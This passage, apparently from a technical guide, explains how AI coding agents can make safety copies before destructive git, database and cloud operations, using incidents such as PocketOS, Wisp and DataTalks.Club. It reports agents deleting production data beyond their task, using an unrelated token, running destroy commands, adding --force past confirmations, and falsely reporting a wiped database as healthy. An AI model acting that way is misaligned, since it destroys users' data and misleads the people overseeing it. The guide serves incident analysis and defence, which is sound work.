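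A commenter called Jarred found that Claude Code had no code that ran this command, and guessed that the developer had asked Claude to schedule it. The author later traced the resets to a tool of their own that was running locally for testing and reset the project folder each time it checked for updates.

The reflog recorded the resets accurately, but it does not record which program ran them. The author had also checked for git processes every 0.1 seconds and found none. Another commenter, kccqzy, pointed out that a git command can start and finish between checks, and suggested replacing `git` with a small wrapper that logs every call before passing it on. If the wrapper also logs the parent process, it can show whether an agent, an editor or a forgotten script ran the command. jeswin's account does not depend on the retracted claim, but it is from memory, with no log to support it.

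### A commit that leaves the files alone

Git normally builds a commit from the index, which also holds whatever the user has staged. It can use a different index file for a single operation, so an agent can record the whole project without touching the user's files, staged changes or current branch:

```bash
set -e
ref="refs/safety/$(date +%Y%m%dT%H%M%S)-$$"
export GIT_INDEX_FILE="$(mktemp -d)/index"
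git read-tree HEAD
git add --all
tree=$(git write-tree)
commit=$(git commit-tree "$tree" -p HEAD -m "safety copy")
unset GIT_INDEX_FILE
git update-ref "$ref" "$commit"
echo "$ref"
```

`read-tree` fills the temporary index from the last commit, and `add --all` updates it to match the files on disk. `write-tree` and `commit-tree` turn the result into a commit. The last git command gives the commit a name so git's cleanup doesn't remove it. Git has to read every tracked file once, but it stores new data only for contents it doesn't already have.

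To include ignored files, the agent can use `git add --all --force`. In many projects this also copies passwords and gigabytes of installed packages, so it is often better to force-add only the paths that matter. In Johan's vault, those would have been the folders of notes. Even then, git doesn't record empty folders, and it stores only a commit hash for another repository nested inside the project.

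OpenAI's Codex used the same method in late 2025. Its source file *ghost_commits.rs* builds a "ghost commit" from a temporary index and adds ignored files only if the caller names them. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, Codex did this before each agent turn. A December 2025 version, described in *codex-git* (2025), also left out large files and folders and listed them in a report. No branch or other name pointed to these commits, so git's cleanup could eventually remove them.

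Codex's undo command originally reset the index along with the files, which destroyed changes that the user had staged. A fix recorded in *codex-git* on 19 December 2025 made it leave the index alone. For a copy made with the script above, the equivalent command, run from the top of the project, is:

`git restore --source="$ref" --overlay --worktree -- .`

`--worktree` limits the change to the files on disk, and `--overlay` stops git from deleting tracked files that did not exist when the agent made the copy. The command still overwrites later edits, so if only one file is damaged, the agent should name that file instead of the dot.

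### Several agents in one repository

Agents working in the same folder share one index, so one agent's `git commit` can include changes that another has staged. *claude code ate my repo* describes ten Claude Code sessions open on one repository. Hooks staged every edited file and committed whatever was staged when a session ended. The index disappeared, probably because two git operations collided, and the next `git add` created a new one with a single file in it. Git treats a file missing from the index as deleted, so the next automatic commit recorded the deletion of about 876 files.

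A model wrote the message for that commit, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files." The files were still on disk, and the author restored the repository from the previous commit. The automatic commits had caused the problem but also made it possible to undo. The author added a check that blocks a commit with more than ten deletions if deletions outnumber additions, and decided to give each session its own worktree.

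A worktree is a second folder attached to the same repository, with its own files, index and `HEAD`. Separate worktrees also seem to improve the agents' work. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), teams of agents in separate worktrees scored 63.3% on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. Teams whose agents shared one workspace and were told not to interfere with each other scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. The study did not measure lost files.

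A new worktree starts from a commit, so it lacks the user's uncommitted changes. The coding assistant *KISS Sorcar* (2026) copies those changes into the worktree and commits them as a baseline. When the agent finishes, KISS Sorcar transfers only the commits made after the baseline. If the project is not in git or has no commits yet, the agent works directly in the user's folder. It can still run this way, but the user loses the worktree's protection when git has no earlier version to restore.

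Worktrees share stashes, although *Git Worktrees for AI Agents* recommends them to stop agents "stashing and popping each other's changes". Git stores the latest stash under the name `refs/stash`, and Nguyễn explains in *Add a place for (not) sharing stuff between worktrees* that worktrees share almost everything under `refs/`. If agent A stashes its work and agent B then stashes in another worktree, A's next `git stash pop` applies B's changes. An agent can avoid this by saving the hash of its own stash and running `git stash apply` with that hash. The names in the script above include the time and a process number for the same reason.

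### Keeping a copy outside the project folder

Stashes, branches and commits from a temporary index are all stored in the project's `.git` folder. Running `rm -rf` on the project deletes them with everything else, as the packaging script did to Johan's vault. Extra worktrees depend on the same `.git` folder, so deleting it leaves their files on disk but removes their history.

A command that rewrites a repository can destroy a backup branch without deleting the folder. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer asked Claude Code to remove a file from the project's entire history. The agent made a backup branch and then ran `git filter-repo --force`, which rewrites every branch unless told otherwise. This left the main branch and the backup pointing to the same damaged history, with 7 of about 32 commits remaining. The command also ran git's garbage collection, which erased the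 old commits, and the developer had never pushed the project to GitHub. The developer rebuilt the project by replaying the commands and edits in Claude Code's session logs.

The developer now recommends `git bundle`, which packs commits into a single file that an agent can store elsewhere:

`git bundle create /mnt/backup/vault.bundle "$ref"`

A forced commit of Johan's notes from a temporary index, bundled onto another disk, would have met both conditions. Copying the folder to that disk would also have worked, with fewer steps to get wrong.

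Pushing sends commits to another machine, so they survive the loss of the computer. An ordinary `git push` does not include stashes or the safety copies made above, so the agent has to push those explicitly, for example with `git push origin "$ref:refs/heads/safety/vault"`. In recent versions of git, `git stash export` can also turn stashes into commits that can be pushed.

The safety of a remote copy depends on the agent's permissions on the server. jeswin's agent once force-pushed to GitHub, an operation that replaces a remote branch's history with the local one. GitHub's branch protection can block force-pushes, but another commenter noted that private personal repositories need a paid account to use it, starting at about $4 a month. Pushing can also publish passwords or private notes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore treats a push as a separate step that a human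 approves.

A git copy doesn't include data stored outside the repository, such as a database elsewhere on the machine. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task in which part of the agent's progress was in a SQLite database outside the repository. They stopped the task partway and gave new agents different starting points. Agents that began with the saved git changes failed in all five attempts, while those that began with a snapshot of the whole machine succeeded in four of five. In the remaining attempt, the agent had the database but overlooked the unfinished work. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the study used, but the study also reports a task in which all the useful progress was in the project's files. Agents that started that task from the git changes succeeded in all four attempts.

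## Dumping tables before a database change: a production database taken for a test one

A dump is the usual safety copy before an agent changes a database that runs on a server. On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a personal web project, which it had treated as disposable. The developer's existing backups restored only part of the data.

### A live database used as scratch space

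The developer, a Reddit user called Alone_Ad_3375, described the loss in a post on r/Anthropic. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening, where the developer says the loss happened within ten minutes of first trying Claude Code. The developer had connected Opus 5 directly to the production database on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, and let it repair the schema by itself. A schema defines a database's tables, their columns and the rules that link them.

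The project managed its schema with Prisma, a database tool for TypeScript programs. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. One version came from the project's migrations, a folder of SQL files that each change the schema by one step. To find out what schema those files produce, Prisma runs them in a scratch database, known as the shadow database:

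1. Prisma connects to the address that follows `--shadow-database-url` and deletes the tables there, without asking for confirmation.
2. It runs the migration files in order, which creates new, empty tables.
3. It reads the structure of those tables and compares it with the other version.

The agent had given the production database's address as that of the shadow database. All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, user accounts, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, were not recreated, even as empty tables, because the outdated migrations folder did not include them.

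*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), Prisma's own account of such losses, explains that Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself. Many hosting services don't allow this, so the user has to supply a shadow database and enter its address. If the production database's address ends up in that field, running a comparison deletes the production data.

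The agent soon stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database mentions a dump made before the command or gives the age of the backups. A dump of such a small project would probably have taken seconds, so time is an unlikely reason for skipping it.

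### Why the agent saw nothing to back up

A better explanation comes from Wisp, a blogging software company that lost its production database to the same command. *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, which Wisp published on 10 July 2026, draws on Claude Code's saved log of the session. The agent was working in a spare git worktree where a developer had left a `.env` settings file containing passwords with full rights to production. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare production with the migrations, and gave the production address for the shadow database too.

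Just before running the command, the agent had written, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. The command itself may have led to this false report, because Prisma had just rebuilt production from the migrations, and comparing the two would have found no difference. Seventy-two seconds after the command, a returning user logged in and received a new account in the empty database.

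Instructing the agent to make a dump before every destructive operation would not have helped here, because the agent had not identified this operation as destructive.

People make this mistake without agents too. Two users of Railway, another hosting service, reported it in May 2026 in posts that don't mention AI. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) described losing about nine months of task records, with no backups. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) had made one manual backup, but only after the wipe, so it was empty. Railway refused to restore either database, saying the users had caused the losses.

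### Forcing a schema onto a database

In early 2026, *What happens when you let an AI agent loose* described a GitHub issue about another loss on Railway. Claude Code ran `drizzle-kit push --force` in a background terminal against a production PostgreSQL database, wiping more than 60 tables of trading data, research results and user records. Railway had made no automatic backups, and the developer could not recover the data. The account is second-hand and does not establish whether the agent mistook the database for a test one or knew it was live.

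Drizzle, like Prisma, manages a database's schema from code. Its `push` command changes the database to match the code without writing migration files that someone could review, according to Makerkit's *Database Migrations*. If the code no longer describes a table, `push` can drop it. With the `--force` option, `push` makes such destructive changes without asking for confirmation.

Madden describes a similar case: a request to add one schema field ended with 87 tables dropped because the `.env` file pointed at production. Madden blames the tools' error messages. When a command stops because it would destroy data, the message often names the option that overrides the stop, and an agent trying to finish its task adds that option. A good time to make a dump is when this message appears, since it warns that data will be lost. Prisma's shadow database gives no such message.

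### Five ways to copy the data

These commands are for PostgreSQL, and `$url` is the database address. The table copy needs a schema called `safety`, which `CREATE SCHEMA safety` creates.

| Form | Command | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dump of one table | `pg_dump -Fc -t public.orders -f orders.dump "$url"` | Other tables, types and functions that the table depends on |
| Dump of the whole database | `pg_dump -Fc -f all.dump "$url"` | Database logins, which belong to the server |
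| Table copy | `CREATE TABLE safety.orders AS SELECT * FROM orders;` | Indexes, constraints, default values, triggers and permissions |
| Renamed table | `ALTER TABLE orders RENAME TO orders_old;` | Nothing, but only one set of the data exists |
| Database branch | `neonctl branches create --name before-change` | Nothing in the database, but it shares storage with the original |

`CREATE TABLE AS` saves the rows, column names and types, but not the indexes or the primary key, the constraint that gives each row a unique identifier. An application may seem to work with the copy at first, but searches will be slower and two orders can get the same number. The copy is therefore better used to refill the original table than to replace it. An agent can also create the copy with `CREATE TABLE safety.orders (LIKE orders INCLUDING ALL)` and then insert the rows. This keeps the indexes, defaults and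 most constraints, but omits triggers and foreign keys, the constraints that link rows in one table to rows in another.

PostgreSQL also uses the word "schema" for a named group of tables, such as `safety`. Most applications keep their tables in one called `public`. In Wisp's accident, Prisma erased only the groups it managed, and a group that belonged to another program survived with months of data. A copy in `public` would have disappeared with the original, while one in `safety` would probably have survived, though not if the whole database had been deleted.

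Renaming a table is like moving a file to a holding directory. It is instant and frees no space. Anything that still uses the old name fails at once, which shows what still depends on the table, and renaming it back fixes the failure. Renaming can replace `DROP TABLE`, but it does not protect against a mistaken `UPDATE`. A later `drizzle-kit push` may also delete a renamed table such as `orders_old`, because the code does not describe it. Moving the table to another schema with `ALTER TABLE orders SET SCHEMA safety` reduces that risk.

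A database branch is a second database that starts with the same contents as the first. Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, makes branches by copy-on-write, so branching even a large database takes seconds and needs little extra space at first. An agent can leave the branch untouched as a safety copy, or try the change there before making it in production. Prisma recommends rehearsing migrations on a throwaway database, but warns that an empty one can't reveal failures that depend on the data, such as a migration failing to add a required column to a table that already has rows. Rehearsing on a branch that contains the production data can catch these failures.

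Supabase designed its preview branches to start without the production rows, so an agent should count the rows in any branch before relying on it. A branch in the same account as the original may also be accessible with the same credentials, as PocketOS's snapshots were.

### What a restore can bring back

`pg_dump` reads everything in one transaction, so the dump is consistent, with every table as it stood at the same moment. When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one as long as a running transaction may need it. `pg_dump` therefore reads the versions that were current when it started, even if the dump takes half an hour.

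Tables dumped by separate commands may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose an agent dumps `customers` at 12:00 and `orders` at 12:05, and a new customer signs up and places an order at 12:03. The `orders` dump includes the order, but the `customers` dump lacks the customer who placed it. On restore, PostgreSQL cannot re-create the foreign key that requires every order to have a customer. Dumping both tables with one command, `pg_dump -t customers -t orders`, avoids the problem.

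Even a consistent dump contains nothing written after it started. If the agent makes a dump at 12:00 and somebody notices the damage at 15:00, restoring over the live tables erases three hours of good orders along with the bad change. The agent can ask the user to pause the application until someone has checked the change. If that isn't possible, it can restore the dump to a separate database and copy only the missing rows into the live one. bushmasterhtps asked Railway for a separate copy because they had already rebuilt the application's tables and started collecting new data.

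The change itself can also block the restore. Suppose a migration renames the column `name` to `full_name` and adds a required column, `country`, with no default value. Restoring only the data fails because the dump refers to a column that no longer exists. Even if the column is renamed back, the restore fails because the old rows have no value for `country`. Restoring the table's structure along with the data also fails, because a table with that name already exists. The `--clean` option of `pg_restore` drops the existing table first, but the drop fails if another table has since gained a foreign key to it.

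After the Opus 5 incident, a data-only restore would have had nowhere to put the blog posts, because the `BlogPost` table was gone. A new, empty database avoids all these conflicts, since the old data goes back into the old structure:

`pg_restore --no-owner --exit-on-error -d "$scratch_url" all.dump`

From there, the agent can adapt the rows to the new schema and move them across. It can also run the same command before the change to test a dump, while it can still replace a bad copy.

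### Dumping only what the change touches

At 100 MB per second, dumping a 200 GB database takes about 33 minutes, and dumping a 500 MB table takes 5 seconds. Over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection (12.5 MB per second), the database takes about four and a half hours and the table takes 40 seconds. Restoring usually takes longer than dumping because PostgreSQL has to rebuild the indexes.

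For a change to one table, the agent should therefore dump that table and any others that the change will affect. Those are not always the tables named in the command. A foreign key can have a cascade rule, so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders. This query lists the tables with a foreign key to `customers`, and a `c` in its second column marks a cascade:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass, confdeltype
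FROM pg_constraint
WHERE contype = 'f' AND confrelid = 'customers'::regclass;
```

The agent has to repeat the query for each table marked `c`, because those deletions can cascade further.

A narrow dump protects the data only if the agent correctly predicts which tables the command will change. Wisp's agent expected `migrate diff` to change no tables, but the command changed every table that Prisma managed. Before running a schema tool on a production database, an agent should dump the whole database, or use a branch or snapshot if a full dump would take too long.

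### Checking which database is at the other end

An agent that is wrong about its target can also make a dump of the wrong database. It might run `pg_dump` with the address in its terminal settings, while the migration tool reads a different address from a file. The agent would then have a perfect copy of the test data and go on to change production. The check, the dump and the change should all use one address:

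```bash
set -euo pipefail
url=$1    # the exact address that the change will use

psql -X -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 "$url" <<'SQL'
\echo host :HOST database :DBNAME user :USER
SELECT count(*) AS users, max("createdAt") AS latest FROM "User";
SQL
```

The agent compares the output with the database that the user asked it to change, and makes the dump only if they match. The database name alone is weak evidence. Supabase calls the main database of every project `postgres`, and bushmasterhtps's database on Railway was called `railway`. The host name usually distinguishes one database from another, but projects that connect through Supabase's shared connection service can also have the same host. In that case, the user name contains the project's identifier.

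The row count and the latest date are harder to misread than the database's address. A test database typically has a handful of invented users and no recent activity. If the newest account is two minutes old, real people are probably using the database. A count of zero is also a warning, because dumping an empty database succeeds and produces a normal-looking file, which is what yura250292's only backup was.

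When a command takes two database addresses, the agent should check both databases. A shadow database should contain nothing that anyone wants to keep, so the agent should stop if it finds even one real user there. Prisma's addresses can also include settings, such as `?schema=public`, that `psql` and `pg_dump` reject. The agent should remove the rejected setting and keep the rest of the address, because a different address could lead it to check the wrong database.

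Wisp's agent treated the comparison as read-only, so it would have had no reason to run this check. The agent software can run the check automatically for every command that uses a database address or a schema tool, however the agent treats the command.

Restricting the agent's database login gives stronger protection. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends a login that can read tables but not change them, with the owner's password stored outside the agent's working folder. With that login, PostgreSQL would have refused to drop the tables. The agent could still make dumps if the login can also read sequences, the counters that number new rows. Wisp's sample commands grant access only to tables, so a full dump would fail on a database that uses sequences. A person or a separate program can then confirm that the dump restores and apply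 the change with other credentials.

Replit, which hosts applications and builds them with an agent, does not let the agent modify the production database. But when the user publishes the application, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to production, including deletions of columns and tables. A mistaken deletion can still reach production this way, so the time to make a dump is just before publishing.

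Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. According to Madden, it also records the schema version in each database, and a migration won't run on a database that isn't at the expected version. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong address, but a test database and a production database at the same version would both pass this check. For databases that Prisma hosts, the company plans a service that runs the migration itself and can make a backup just before. The agent would only have permission to request the migration, so the backup would not depend on the agent identifying the database correctly.

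## Snapshots deleted together with the original: PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

A hosting platform can back up a database without relying on the agent to identify it, but one command may delete the backups along with the original. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms and other rental businesses, lost both on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the deletion happened the afternoon before he posted, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) shows that the post dates from 25 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the case under 27 April instead.

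### One request to Railway

Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the service for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting service Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

1. The agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
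2. The agent sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the token and a volume's ID.
3. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
4. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the task, which gave the agent no reason to touch production.

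The project's rules told the agent never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked, but they did not prevent it from sending a destructive request to Railway, the hosting service. A rule to make a backup first might not have helped. If the agent had used Railway's backup feature, the same request would have deleted the new backup too. A dump on another machine would have survived, but an agent that thought it was deleting staging data might have dumped the staging database.

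### What PocketOS lost and recovered

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. It got the software running again, but without the bookings and customer accounts added since then. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

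The OECD entry describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post "30+ hours" is the time since the deletion, during which Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running on the old backup when he wrote that. On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the missing three months of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

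In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. He said Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He also wrote that the request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that some of their contents may have survived. The post doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

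Other customers could not count on the same recovery. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request. In the help thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for help with a database that had no configured backups. When told that Railway could do nothing, docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups.

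### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to API requests and to the deletion of backups. A deleted volume can now be recovered during the delay, much like a file moved to a holding directory.

Two days is enough if somebody notices quickly, as Crane did. But if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend may not find out until Monday. The delay also doesn't protect tables that an agent drops without deleting the volume. For that case, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes so that a user can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The user has to turn it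 on before the accident.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the page for creating tokens hadn't made the choice clear. As he described them, these limits restrict where a token works, but not which operations it allows. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one created to manage production domains could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

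In November 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators could see and revoke every workspace token. Previously, only a token's creator could do so. PocketOS had a broader, account-wide token, so the new token page might not have listed it.

Railway's *Backups* documentation still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Customers had raised this before the PocketOS loss. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny explained that they often wiped test volumes and feared wiping a production volume by mistake.

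### A Terraform command that deleted the snapshots

Two months before the PocketOS loss, Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free data courses, along with the snapshots its founder, Alexey Grigorev, could see. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, who publishes as alexeyondata, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

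Grigorev managed the course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. `terraform apply` creates any resources that are in the configuration but not in the state file. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving another website to AWS and wanted to add it to the course platform's Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he chose to combine them because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

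Grigorev's state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources and stopped the command, then asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. While Claude was deleting them one at a time, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.

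Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove resources that Terraform had created. That works only if the state file lists only the duplicates. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the production system was intact until the agent swapped the state files and ran `destroy`.

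`terraform destroy` normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, and the option of that name skips this confirmation. Running `terraform plan -destroy` first would have printed the same list, including the production database, without deleting anything.

AWS had been making a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. The event log recorded the latest one, but Grigorev couldn't open it. He upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. Terraform's deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database, but the support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was from 2 a.m. on the day of the deletion, it was 21 hours old when the database was deleted,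 so anything students submitted in between would have been missing.

AWS's database service, RDS, has two kinds of snapshot. It makes automated ones on a schedule and by default deletes them with the database. It keeps manual ones until somebody deletes them separately. An agent can make a manual snapshot of a database called `courses` before a risky change:

```bash
set -e
id="before-cleanup-$(date +%Y%m%d-%H%M%S)"
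aws rds create-db-snapshot \
  --db-instance-identifier courses --db-snapshot-identifier "$id"
aws rds wait db-snapshot-available --db-snapshot-identifier "$id"
```

The last command waits until the snapshot is complete. Terraform did not create this snapshot, so it is not in the state file and `terraform destroy` does not delete it.

### The safeguards that Grigorev added

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in S3, AWS's file storage service. He also moved the state file to S3, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which makes a delete command fail until someone switches the protection off. As he points out, a command can do that. An agent that reads the error message and has the necessary permission may run that command, just as agents add `--force` to database commands.

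The agent no longer runs Terraform. It can help write a plan, but Grigorev reviews the plan and runs the commands himself. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block each dangerous command.

Another safeguard tests the backups. Every night at about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table and stops the database without deleting it, so Grigorev pays for storage but not for computing time. The program then deletes the previous night's test database. This leaves him with a recent copy that has passed a basic check.

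A Swedish television production shows the risk of relying on an untested backup. The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and found human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* had repeated a newspaper report that an AI agent deleted the season. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027.

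### What a snapshot shares with its source

A copy-on-write snapshot protects well against deleting files on a disk but poorly against deleting the disk itself, because it shares data with the live disk. Snapshots can depend on their source in other ways, even when their data is stored elsewhere.

| What the copy and the original share | How both can disappear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The disk fails, or someone deletes the volume that holds both | A snapshot on the same physical disk |
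| A lifecycle rule | Deleting the original triggers deletion of the copy | Automated RDS snapshots |
| Credentials | Someone deletes each of them with the same token | A manual RDS snapshot |
| An account | Someone closes or takes over the account | Copies in two regions of one AWS account |
| An encryption key | Someone deletes the key, and neither is readable | A snapshot encrypted with the database's own key |

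LVM, which manages disks on many Linux systems, has some snapshots that depend on the original volume and others that do not. A traditional LVM snapshot stores only the old contents of blocks that have changed since it was taken, and reads every other block from the original. It is useless without the original, so LVM removes it when someone deletes that volume. A "thin" snapshot has its own map of all its blocks in a shared pool, so it survives deletion of the original volume but not the loss of the pool.

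ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, will not delete a file system that still has snapshots. Its error message suggests adding the option `-r`, and an agent that does so deletes both the file system and its snapshots.

Crane blamed shared storage for the loss of PocketOS's backups. Abdelwahab described a cascading delete, in which Railway's system removed the records of the backups along with the record of the volume. Such a lifecycle rule can make a backup inaccessible even if its data is on another disk.

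A copy called a "backup" may or may not survive the deletion of the original. At the cloud host Raff Technologies, deleting a virtual machine also deletes its snapshots, backup schedules and backup files. By contrast, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes volume backups kept in separate "vaults", from which a customer can restore data after losing the volume. The first backup is a full copy, as with AWS's EBS snapshots.

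### A test before the command

Before relying on a safety copy, an agent can check whether the command it is about to run, or the token it holds, could also delete the copy.

The agent can look up what else a deletion command removes. Railway's documentation had a one-line warning, and `terraform plan -destroy` prints the full list. If the command would also delete the copy, the copy doesn't protect against this accident (*q* is zero in the cost rule), and the agent needs another copy stored elsewhere. If the documentation leaves this unclear, it is safer to assume that the copy will be deleted too.

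Checking the token means finding out what it permits, which may be more than its owner intended. On AWS, this command shows whether a role, a named set of permissions, can delete a particular snapshot:

```bash
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn "$role" \
  --action-names rds:DeleteDBSnapshot \
  --resource-arns "$copy"
```

The command returns `allowed` or a form of `deny` and deletes nothing. If an agent lacks permission to run it, the person who sets up the agent can run it once.

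A copy that passes only the first half of the test still has some value because it survives the planned command, but a later mistake can delete it. Claude Opus 5 made such a mistake when it tried to remove a misplaced backup and deleted the user's profile. A manual snapshot that the agent could delete is probably enough for a test database, but if the database holds the only record of customers' bookings, the agent should have no way to delete the copy.

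Git copies inside the project folder are lost whenever the command deletes the folder. A database dump on the developer's laptop would survive a deletion request to Railway like the one in the PocketOS case, because Railway can't delete files on the laptop. The agent could still delete the dump with `rm`, but that would take a second, unrelated mistake.

### The 3-2-1 rule

A common backup rule is to keep three copies of the data, counting the original, on two types of storage, with one copy at another site. The photographer Peter Krogh popularised this 3-2-1 rule in the 2000s, when the main dangers were broken disks, fires and theft. Two types of storage are unlikely to fail at the same time, and a fire at one site does not reach the other.

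A company can satisfy the rule and still lose every copy to an agent's mistake. It might have its live database on a cloud disk, a snapshot in separate storage and a copy in another country. If one administrator's token can delete all three, an agent that finds the token can delete them in seconds. The distance between the copies doesn't protect them, because the agent sends its requests over the network.

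Some backup companies therefore recommend 3-2-1-1-0, which adds one offline or unchangeable copy and a test restore with zero errors. The extra copy guards against a stolen or misused token, and the test guards against failures like the one TV4 reported.

The three-copy rule applies to regular backups, which protect against many kinds of loss over a long time. Before a destructive operation, an agent usually needs one safety copy outside the operation's reach, because that copy only has to survive the operation and its aftermath. If regular backups are missing or days old, though, the safety copy may be the only one, and the agent should tell the user so before going on.

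### Copies that nobody can delete early

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. S3's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can override it, including the account's owner, and the only way to delete the file early is to close the AWS account. Google Cloud lets customers set a minimum retention period for the backups in a vault.

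S3's versioning, which Grigorev turned on, gives weaker protection. When someone deletes a file from a versioned bucket (S3's term for a storage folder), S3 hides it but keeps the old version, which a user with the right permission can permanently delete. If Terraform manages the bucket and its configuration includes `force_destroy`, a single `terraform destroy` can remove the bucket and all its versions. Grigorev avoids this by keeping backups out of Terraform's control.

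A lock has to last long enough for somebody to notice the damage, but every extra day costs money. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for bucket storage, so a 200 GB dump costs $3 a month. An agent that makes 20 such dumps a day and locks each for 30 days will eventually be storing 600 dumps, or 120,000 GB, which costs $1,800 a month. Locking them for three days reduces the bill to $180.

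The agent also can't correct a mistake in a locked copy. If it uploads the wrong folder, or one that contains passwords, the copy stays there until the lock expires, so short locks suit safety copies better than the locks of months or years that companies use for financial records.

### Credentials that can create but not delete

An agent that can write a safety copy can often delete it, because many credentials allow both. Railway's guide has a sample script that dumps a database on a schedule and uploads each dump to a bucket. The guide then suggests adding a command to delete old dumps. That command requires a key that can delete files, so an agent that finds the key can erase every dump. The guide also tells the user to create the bucket in the same project as the database, although it mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative.

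Many storage services can separate the two powers. This AWS policy lets an agent upload files to one folder of a bucket and do nothing else:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::safety-copies/agent/*"
  }]
}
```

The policy alone doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a good copy with an empty file, because uploading a file under an existing name replaces the old one. With versioning on, S3 keeps the earlier version, which the agent has no permission to delete. RDS also has separate permissions for creating and deleting snapshots, `rds:CreateDBSnapshot` and `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`.

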